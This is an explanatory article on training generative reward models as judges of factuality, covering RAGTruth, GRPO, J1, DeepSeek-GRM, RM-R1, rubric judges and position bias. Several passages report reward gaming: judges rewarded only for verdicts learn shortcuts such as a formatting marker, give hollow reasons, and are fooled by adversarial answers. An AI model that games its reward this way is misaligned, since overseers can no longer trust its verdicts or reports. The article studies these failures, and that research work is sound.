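# Generative reward models trained with fine-grained reinforcement learning as judges of factuality

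## Background: models that judge other models' answers

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of another model's answer, usually with reasons. A program then extracts a reward from the assessment. Developers use these models to train other language models, to pick the best of several answers, and to score systems in tests. A model that judges factuality has to determine whether an answer is faithful to its sources or whether it is true, which are slightly different tasks.

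A reward model, generative or not, assigns a value to an answer. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to choose the better answer in each pair, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human graders in this last stage because people could not grade every answer.

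Some tasks don't need a model to judge the answers. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run a piece of code against its tests, and researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such checkers need a known answer and that many of them return only a pass or fail at the very end. A summary of a news article has no answer key, so a person or a model has to compare it with the article.

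### Scalar and generative reward models

The older design outputs a number and no text. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score, and train it on people's choices between answers. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

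Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Scores of 3 and 1 give the first answer an 88% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 101, because only the difference enters the formula. This is awkward for fact-checking because the scores can rank two summaries, but no point on the scale means "free of unsupported claims". Developers who want such a point can instead train the scalar model on right-or-wrong labels, so that its output estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

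A scalar verifier scores an answer without explaining the score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares one with a generative verifier, which works through the solution step by step before giving a verdict, on a grade-school arithmetic problem. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus at $10 each with 20% off for the bundle. He saves $34. The solution under review counted only one of the two bundled services and got $42. The scalar verifier gave that solution a 0.999 probability of being correct, while the generative verifier found the faulty step and gave 0.0015. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their method, so it shows how a written check can catch an error, but not how often it does.

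Researchers have treated grading as text prediction. They trained a language model to continue the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the version that reasons first, they sampled 32 chains of reasoning and averaged the scores. Using this grader to choose among another model's solutions raised the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, from 73% to 93.4%.

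Mahan and colleagues applied the approach to human preferences two months later. Their judge receives two answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with the letter of the better one. On held-out preference data close to the training set, an 8-billion-parameter model that they only prompted to reason agreed with the labels 67.75% of the time, while their scalar models and their best generative ones all scored around 73–74%. But the generative judges did better than Bradley–Terry models on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning the judge only on its own successful reasoning left it at 67.4%, no better than before, whereas a method that contrasted successful with failed reasoning raised it to 73.9%. Reinforcement learning, which other groups applied to judges from 2025 on, also learns from failures.

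*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes criteria and a critique, then grades each answer from 1 to 10, and a program extracts the grade from the text. Because sampled critiques can differ, developers can draw several and add up the grades, whereas a scalar model returns the same number every time. The paper also describes a hybrid, the semi-scalar model, which writes a critique but outputs its score as a separate number.

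### Grading one answer or choosing between two

For example, a user might ask how to prepare for an ultrasound. The retrieved passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32, and gives weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures. A model answers that the user should book "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures".

In pointwise judgment, the judge receives the question, the passage and only this answer, which it grades with a label such as "contains a hallucination" or a mark such as 4 out of 10. In pairwise judgment, the judge also receives a rival answer, perhaps one that recommends weeks 24 to 30, and outputs which of the two is better. A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether the winner is any good, because the judge would have had to pick one even if the rival answer had recommended weeks 10 to 12.

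Pairwise judges also suffer from position bias, meaning their verdict may change when the answers swap places. Pointwise judges avoid this bias because they see only one answer at a time. However, pairwise labels are easier to collect, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one on a scale. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, uses pairwise labels to train both kinds of judge. During training, its pointwise judge scores two answers separately and receives a reward if the better answer got the higher score.

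### Faithfulness and factual correctness

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as agreement between an answer and the documents supplied with the question, and correctness as factual accuracy. If a listing gives a restaurant's closing time as nine o'clock but the restaurant has since changed it to ten, the answer "it closes at nine" is faithful but incorrect, and "it closes at ten" is correct but unfaithful. An answer can also have both properties or neither. Ma and colleagues had people label every sentence of their data for each property separately.

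The line between unfaithful and factually incorrect answers is harder to draw on real text than the definitions suggest. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about when Orwell wrote *1984*. The document gives the year of publication, 1949, and the model answers that Orwell wrote the book that year, although Ma and colleagues say he wrote it in 1948. They attribute the error to relying too much on a correct but misleading source. A strict reader could object that a publication date doesn't support a claim about when the book was written, so the answer was also unfaithful.

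Papers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. Broadly, it means content that the supplied documents, or the facts, do not support. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, uses it only for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and calls agreement with world knowledge "factuality"; other surveys use "hallucination" to cover both. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) formally defines two labeling criteria. Faithfulness counts any claim that the reference does not support as a hallucination, while factual correctness counts only contradictions and untrue claims. A true detail that the model added from memory is therefore an error under the first criterion but not the second, so a hallucination score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the labels followed.

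### RAGTruth

Much of the work on training judges of faithfulness relies on one dataset. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected answers that models had written from supplied documents, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation, and had people mark the unsupported text. The ultrasound answer above comes from it. The dataset covers three tasks:

| Task | Source material | Inputs | Answers with a hallucination |
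|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Three retrieved passages per everyday question | 989 | 29.1% |
| Text from structured data | Yelp business records with customer reviews | 1,033 | 68.6% |
| Summarization | CNN/Daily Mail articles and recent news | 943 | 30.9% on the former, 27.6% on the latter |

Six models answered each of the 2,965 inputs, for a total of 17,790 answers. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 43.1% of the answers and marked 14,289 spans in all. Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs, 150 per task, for testing. Later papers often count answers instead of inputs; *LUMINA* (2025), for instance, lists 15,090 for training and 2,700 for testing.

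Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field worked on each answer independently. They highlighted the exact words at fault and classified each span as an evident conflict with the source, a subtle conflict, evident baseless information or subtle baseless information. They agreed on 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of spans, and a third review settled the larger differences. Span labels are therefore noisier than answer labels, which matters for any method that rewards a judge for matching them.

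Two labeling rules affect what a judge learns from this data. The annotators counted any claim the source did not mention as a hallucination, even if it might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They tagged these spans separately so that others could exclude them. They also counted it as a hallucination when a model treated an empty field in a business record as a "no". Both rules suit products that must answer strictly from documents. Because of these rules, a judge trained on the labels will flag true statements that the source does not support.

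RAGTruth is also dated, since its answers come from two OpenAI models, three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. The four open models produced nearly nine in ten of the hallucinated answers, so a judge trained on the dataset learns mostly from the mistakes of weak models.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score judges on RAGTruth with three measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination. Recall is the share of answers with a hallucination that the judge flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

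$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to look for hallucinations, it reached a recall of 97.9% but a precision of only 46.9%, so more than half of its alarms were false. The resulting F1 of 63.4% sounds better than it is, because a judge that flags every answer would get 60.2% on a test where 43.1% of the answers contain a hallucination, as in RAGTruth as a whole.

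Judges with similar F1 scores can also make different kinds of errors. Niu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2-13B had a precision of 76.9%, a recall of 80.7% and an F1 of 78.7%. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei trained a smaller judge. Its F1 on the test set was almost the same, at 78.1%, but its precision was 85.9% and its recall 71.6%, so it raises fewer false alarms and misses more hallucinations.

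These figures are all response-level, meaning that they score whole answers. Span-F1 applies the same formula to characters. Precision is the share of the judge's marked characters that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's marked characters that the judge also marked. In the ultrasound answer, the human span is 58 characters long, from "between" to "pictures". A judge that marked only the 23 characters of "between 20 and 32 weeks" would have located the mistake, but its span-F1 would be 0.57, with perfect precision and 40% recall.

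### Two training loops

Yu and colleagues' project contains two rounds of reinforcement learning, and it is easy to mix them up.

The judge and the generator are trained in separate loops. In the first, the judge receives a source and an answer and writes a judgment, which a fixed rule compares with the human label. In the second, the generator receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the trained judge's verdict on that answer becomes the generator's reward. The second loop uses no human labels, so the generator learns from the judge's mistaken verdicts as if they were correct.

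The labels used to train a judge can also be synthetic. Whitehouse and colleagues generated theirs this way, for example by asking a model to answer a distorted version of a prompt and treating that answer as the worse one in a pair.

A reward is fine-grained if it depends on parts of a judgment as well as the final verdict. Such rewards can be used to train the judge or the generator, and Yu and colleagues used them for both. Their judge receives a bonus for marking the right spans, and their generator receives a penalty equal to the share of its answer that the judge marked, so 50 marked characters in a 500-character answer give a penalty of 0.1. A claim that "fine-grained rewards help" could mean that they improve the judge or that they improve the generator, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative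 Reward Models*, found that in creative writing, judges that were more accurate on fixed answers usually trained worse generators.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Both loops commonly use the same algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO omits that network and instead compares several attempts at the same input.

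For a judge it goes as follows. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ outputs, called rollouts, for one input: say, eight written judgments of the same answer. A rule gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which yields the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

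If six of the eight judgments reach the right verdict and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The update makes the correct judgments more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

This arithmetic has two consequences for judges. First, multiplying every reward in a group by ten changes nothing, because the division cancels it, as Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*. Shrinking the reward for an easy kind of case therefore cannot by itself rebalance training. Second, if all eight judgments earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input, even if all eight were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*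 (2026) describes this problem. A finer reward can help, because eight judgments with the same verdict may still mark different words and so earn different rewards.

The full objective, which training maximizes, adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

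The ratio $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current model $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the version that produced it. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good rollout's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this drift. *DeepSeekMath* used a group size of 64 and a $\beta$ of 0.04.

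Later training recipes differ in how tightly they limit changes to the model. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the drift penalty and loosens the upper clipping limit, to encourage exploration. Yu and colleagues also loosen the upper limit but keep the penalty. The DeepSeek-GRM team made the penalty stronger than usual so that the judge would keep to its output format without a separate format reward.

The basic version of GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Even a reward computed from individual spans is therefore combined into one number, which applies equally to the good and bad parts of the judge's reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a step-level version, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps.

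## Training a judge by reinforcement learning on its verdicts

The simplest way to train a judge with GRPO is to reward only its verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, call this the mainstream approach to training generative reward models. It takes few resources and raises scores on most tests of judging, but it leaves the judge's reasons unchecked.

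### The recipe

Developers start with cases where they know the right verdict. These are usually pairs of answers with the better one labeled, although single answers with a known grade also work. A prompt tells the model to reason about the case and then write its verdict, such as A or B, between two fixed tags. The model writes several judgments of each case, and a short program extracts each verdict and compares it with the label.

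Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used the plainest version of the reward as a baseline for their own method:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}}$$

The first term is 1 if the output has the required format, and the second is 1 if the verdict matches the label. Otherwise, each is 0. Suppose the model writes seven judgments of one pair. Four have the right format and verdict, two have the right format but the wrong verdict, and one never reaches a readable verdict. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of 0.73, so the advantages are +0.78, −0.59 and −1.96. GRPO then makes the four correct judgments, including all their reasoning, more probable.

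Supervised fine-tuning needs a good explanation for the judge to imitate in each training case, while reinforcement learning needs only the label. The model writes its own explanations, and the update favors those that end in the right verdict. As Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek point out, any existing set of human preferences or graded answers can therefore supply the reward. *Think-J* (Huang, He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a rule-based reward of this kind after brief initial training on curated examples. The resulting judge did better than both generative and classifier-based judges without extra human annotation.

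The reward rule varies slightly between projects, but most researchers find that they can drop the format reward. Chen and colleagues dropped it from their full method because their judge had already learned the format by imitation, and Whitehouse and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from it in J1.

Some teams score a wrong verdict −1 and others score it 0. Under GRPO this makes no difference, because both schemes give the same advantages. Yet Whitehouse and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 48.3% without the penalty and 42.0% with it on one benchmark of 205 pairs, and 42.0% without it and 44.9% with it on another of 350. If the penalty was the only change, these differences are probably due to chance, and they roughly show how much two runs of the same recipe can differ on a small test.

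### J1

Meta's J1 (Whitehouse et al., ICLR 2026) is the most thorough study of this method. Whitehouse and colleagues wanted a single judge for both questions with a checkable answer, such as math problems, and open-ended requests, such as help with a letter. They turned both into the same task of reading a prompt and two answers and picking the better answer.

Nobody labeled the 22,000 pairs by hand, and the method for identifying the worse answer depended on the kind of prompt. For 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, a model generated solutions, and one that didn't reach the known result became the worse answer. The 17,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, had no known result, so the worse answer was a reply to a distorted version of the request. If a user asked for a vegetarian menu for six, for example, the worse answer might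 be a good menu for some other occasion.

Synthetic labels limit what the judge can learn. A reply to a distorted request usually fails to address the original request rather than stating something false, and a judge can catch a wrong math solution by redoing the calculation. Neither kind of training pair requires the judge to compare a claim with a source document, so J1's results are evidence about judging in general and only indirectly about faithfulness.

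#### Swapping the answers

Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair into the same training batch to counter position bias. They also tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

PPE Correctness is a benchmark of 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with known solutions in general knowledge, science, math, coding and instruction-following. Before training as a judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters changed its verdict on 44.1% of the pairs when the answers swapped places. It was right in both orders on only 30.2%, slightly better than the 25% expected from random guessing. Training on both orders reduced the share of changed verdicts to 36.8%, about the same as training on one random order per pair (36.7%). The consistency reward reduced it to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders to 43.9%,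 while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than a point.

#### Pairwise and pointwise versions

The pairwise judge comes in three versions, which output a verdict, a score for each answer, or both. At 8 billion parameters, they performed about equally well on PPE Correctness, with 59.2%, 59.7% and 59.3% respectively. The pointwise judge learns from the same pairs but gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. A multitask judge trains on both pairwise and pointwise tasks.

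Whitehouse and colleagues compared these versions on PPE Correctness, with all figures in percent:

| Judge | Form | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Changed verdicts or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70B | Pairwise | 72.9 | 61.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama, 70B | Pointwise | – | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen, 32B | Pairwise | 74.6 | 65.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, 32B | Pointwise | – | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen, 32B, multitask | Pairwise | 76.8 | 67.0 | 17.0 |
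| Qwen, 32B, multitask | Pointwise | – | 70.6 | 10.5 |

A pointwise judge can give both answers the same score, and the table counts such ties as errors. The pairwise judges do better than the pointwise ones on ordinary accuracy but worse on the strict measure, which requires the right verdict in both orders of the answers. Because of the higher ordinary accuracy, Whitehouse and colleagues used the multitask judge in its pairwise form for their main results.

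This advantage mostly comes from how the table treats ties. Settling them by coin toss would bring the three pointwise judges to about 72%, 76% and 76%, close to the pairwise figures for a single order. The two kinds of judge seem to be about equally good at telling the answers apart, but on close calls the pairwise judges change their verdict when the order is swapped, while the pointwise judges give a tie. Averaging several scores removes most ties. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the pointwise Llama judge from 65.0% to 74.8%, but took 32 times as much computation.

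The multitask judge did better in each form than the judge trained on that form alone. This is useful for fact-checking, where a developer may have pairwise labels but need a judge that can grade a single answer.

#### Scores against larger models

Whitehouse and colleagues also compared J1 with general-purpose reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders of the two responses.

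| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | J1-Qwen-32B, multitask | OpenAI o1-mini | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 66.5 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 93.6 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 88.1 | 90.3 | 80.8 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench | 70.8 | 71.4 | 64.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 70.0 | 77.1 | 62.9 | 66.8 | 71.7 |
| Average | 77.3 | 80.8 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

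J1 has the best average, but o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are slightly ahead on PPE, and o3 is clearly ahead on JudgeBench, which has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and code. The RewardBench comparison favors J1 because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the judge to report.

Much of J1's performance came from its base model. Before the training, Qwen3-32B already matched o3's average score, and the training added 3.5 points. The two Llama models, which don't reason at length by default, gained 13.6 points (8B) and 10.7 points (70B).

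The fairest test of reinforcement learning is to compare J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge built from the same Llama models and trained on the same data. EvalPlanner used direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed collection of good and bad judgments instead of new ones sampled during training. J1, which used reinforcement learning, had an average score 5.7 points higher than EvalPlanner's at 8 billion parameters, but only 1.8 points higher at 70 billion.

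### DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1

Two other judges from the spring of 2025 keep the reward for the verdict and add instructions about what to write before it.

DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles for judging answers to the given prompt. Liu and colleagues tested whether such principles help on hard chat examples, using Gemma-2-27B, the model they later trained. It picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with principles that had already led GPT-4o to the right grade. Good principles helped, but the model didn't write them reliably, so the researchers also trained it to write better ones.

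Training has two stages, and in the first the judge learns to imitate successful critiques. Liu and colleagues sampled several critiques per case and discarded those with wrong grades, along with cases so easy that every critique was right. For hard cases they put the right answer in the prompt, but the resulting critiques sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge earns +1 if it gives the best of several answers strictly the highest grade, or if its grade for a single answer exactly matches the label. Otherwise it earns −1.

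The finished judge averaged 69.9 on a set of reward-model benchmarks. It reached 72.8 when it sampled 32 judgments per case and a second reward model filtered out the weaker half, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning also raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7 without training the judge to imitate selected critiques.

RM-R1 has the judge classify the task first. For a chat request, the judge writes a weighted rubric and compares the answers against it. For a math or coding problem, it works out its own solution and then checks the answers. Chen and colleagues first trained the judge to imitate nearly 9,000 model-written examples of this procedure, then trained it with GRPO. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations in these examples. About a quarter were wrong, and OpenAI's o3 corrected those after being given the correct verdicts.

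The best RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks. The strongest earlier model in the comparison, a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8. Chen and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time and measured the effect on RewardBench:

| Version of the 32B judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5 |
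| With self-written rubrics | 90.1 |
| With task classification as well | 90.8 |
| With imitation beforehand (RM-R1) | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone accounts for most of the gain on this benchmark (3.7 of 5.6 points), but they conclude that it is not enough. Their better argument is that training can be unstable without an imitation stage. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model that skipped this stage, the reward fell sharply near the end of training.

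They also tested whether the written reasoning improves the judge. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to output only the verdict. It averaged 77.4 on the three benchmarks, while the RM-R1 judge built on that model averaged 81.2. The two scored almost the same on RewardBench (90.9 and 91.4) and were furthest apart on RMB (65.9 and 73.0), a broader test of helpfulness and harmlessness.

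The three projects started from different models, so differences between their scores are weak evidence about their training methods. For example, J1's multitask judge scored 76.8% on PPE Correctness and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, but Qwen3-32B, the model J1's judge started from, already scored 66.5% before it was trained as a judge.

### A verdict on each criterion

A judge can also give several verdicts on one answer and earn a reward for each. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a judge at Huawei to help train a model that answers questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, with about three criteria on average.

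When a criterion has an exact target, such as a time or a position in the image, the judge copies the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The judge isn't given the target, because it might copy the value from there instead of from the answer. Other criteria, such as whether the answer means the same as a reference text, need interpretation. The judge scores these as no credit, half credit or full credit.

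Several stronger models scored each answer independently, and the researchers used the median credit for each criterion as the training label. If three models gave 0, 1 and 1, the label would be 1, so a single erratic grader has little influence. An error that most of the graders share would still end up in the labels.

During training, the judge receives a format reward if its output is valid JSON, a standard data format, with every field filled in properly. It also receives a content reward, which averages its results over all the criteria. Getting two of three criteria right earns 0.67, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would be the same for two right as for none. The judge writes its reasoning too, but this text doesn't affect the reward.

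On 1,000 held-out examples, the untrained model executed and scored 71.7% of the criteria correctly. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning reached 95.0%. The share of answers with every criterion right rose from 51.9% to 85.5% with fine-tuning and 87.3% with reinforcement learning. Imitation through supervised fine-tuning therefore produced nearly all of the improvement. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the stronger models, since no human labels were involved.

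Yu, Wang and colleagues then tested the judge on deliberately bad answers. It wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of checks on answers that discussed the question without settling on a final answer, and in 18.0% of checks on answers written to fool it. Without the program that compares values, the second figure rose to 21.2%, but accuracy on ordinary answers stayed about the same, so a test on ordinary answers would have missed this weakness.

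### What the verdict doesn't show

A correct verdict earns full reward however the judge reached it. This is a bigger problem for a judge choosing between two answers than it is in math, because the judge will be right half the time by guessing, while faulty math reasoning rarely ends in the right number. If the judge guesses in all eight judgments of a pair, about four will be right. Each of those gets an advantage of +1, so GRPO makes the reasoning in those judgments more probable even though it played no part in the result.

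Over many cases, lucky guesses mostly add noise, because the same empty argument precedes a wrong verdict about as often as a right one. A bad reason that tends to coincide with the label does more harm, because it keeps earning rewards. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in Skywork, a public preference dataset. In about 30% of the data, the worse answers consistently contained a particular formatting marker and the better ones did not. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by rejecting whichever answer had the marker. Chen and colleagues removed those pairs, but other shortcuts may go unnoticed because rewarding verdicts doesn't reveal them.

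In one of the RM-R1 paper's examples, the judge reaches the correct verdict for a doubtful reason. Two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning preferred the first list because it was comprehensive and well organized. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the second because the first included what it called untypical symptoms, such as vision loss. Yet vision loss is a known complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. Since the verdict matched the label, the doubtful medical claim would not have reduced RM-R1's reward.

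Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often judges give poor reasons for correct verdicts. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique failed this comparison in 44% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini itself. On math problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. The figures for judging may be somewhat too high, since a judge can have a good reason that the human annotator didn't mention.

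*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. One answer exceeds the limit and leaves out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly preferred the other answer, but partly because that answer's heading included "Under 100 Characters" and it used emojis. o3-mini gave none of the four reasons that human experts had listed. The larger o3 reached the same verdict and gave three of them, including the length. If the reward depended only on the verdict, both judgments would have received the same score.

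Training a judge on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge this way and measured the share of human experts' reasons that it reproduced. This fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on data like that used in training, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of the judge's stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Another model labeled these reasons, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change is large. The researchers suggest that because careful checking is hard and hardly affects the reward, the judge shifts toward easier cues that produce the same verdicts. Adding a reward for matching the human reasons reversed the trend.

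The same gap exists in fact-checking. A judge could label the ultrasound answer from RAGTruth "contains a hallucination" based on the false claim that the passage never mentions week 20. It would earn the same reward as a judge that identified the answer's actual error, the wrong weeks for the best pictures.

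## Scalar scores, pairwise choices and pointwise grades compared

GRPO trains a generator using one number for each answer in a group, so a pairwise judge's choices must first be converted into numbers. The table compares the three forms for a group of eight answers to one question.

| | Scalar score | Pairwise choice | Pointwise written grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Any number, so ties are rare | One winner per comparison, or 0 to 7 wins per answer | A few steps, such as 1 to 10, so ties are common |
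| Consistency | Same score every time | May change with the order of the answers, and may go in circles | No order effect, but grades vary between samples |
| Cost | 8 calls, with no text to generate | 28 calls to compare every pair once | 8 calls |
| Absolute standard | Only if the training labels had one | None | Only if the training labels had one |

### Why factuality needs an absolute verdict

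Suppose a generator writes eight answers to the ultrasound question from RAGTruth, and all eight give the wrong weeks. A pointwise judge that correctly labels them all "contains a hallucination" gives them the same reward, so the generator learns nothing from the group. A pairwise judge still has to pick winners. If the reward is the number of wins and there are no ties, the rewards run from 0 to 7 and the top answer gets an advantage of +1.53, so GRPO makes a false answer more probable. The top answer in a group of eight faithful ones would get the same advantage, perhaps only because of its length or tone.

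Ranking false answers can still be useful because an answer with one false claim is better than one with four, and a ranking can reward that difference while a yes-or-no verdict can't. But a developer can't tell from an answer's rank whether it is fit to publish.

Pairwise judging also takes more calls than pointwise judging. Comparing every pair of $n$ answers takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls, which is 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen, and judging each pair in both orders doubles that. A pointwise judge needs one call per answer. A knockout tournament reduces the pairwise total to roughly $n \log n$ comparisons, and comparing every answer with a single reference answer reduces it to about $n$. However, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that the work behind the single-reference method didn't measure how much accuracy the method loses.

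### Order effects and cycles

Recent measurements show that position bias is still large when the answers are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 Guardian science articles. They held each summary to about a tenth of the article's length, because without this limit the judges had picked the longer summary in 74% of decided pairs. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

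In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. With the article last, it favored the second position. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and having the judge reflect before deciding reduced the disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%.

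The summaries in each pair were very similar, so these rates mostly apply to pairs that are hard to rank. Such pairs are probably common in GRPO too, since a group consists of one model's answers to one prompt. Zarei and colleagues measured only whether each judge was consistent, not whether it was correct.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli found in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) that verdicts that change with the order of the answers are also much less accurate. They tested four small judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. Between 31.5% and 50.4% of the verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. When the verdict stayed the same, the judges were right 60–69% of the time. When it changed, their verdict in the original order was right 47–51% of the time, about chance. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, so random variation wasn't the cause.

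Correcting for the bias is difficult because it differs between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports how three judges compared machine-written news summaries from *SummEval*. Among the pairs where order affected the outcome, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders for 794 pairs and the first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second for 68 and the first for 38. Training helps, but with J1's consistency reward, more than a quarter of the verdicts on PPE Correctness still changed with the order.

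Pairwise choices can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that no ranking fits all three. Grades can't form a cycle if each answer has a single number, because numbers have an order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles generally became more common as the compared models got closer in quality, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more of them than GPT-4-Turbo. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that having a pairwise judge reason before choosing made it more accurate but led to more cycles.

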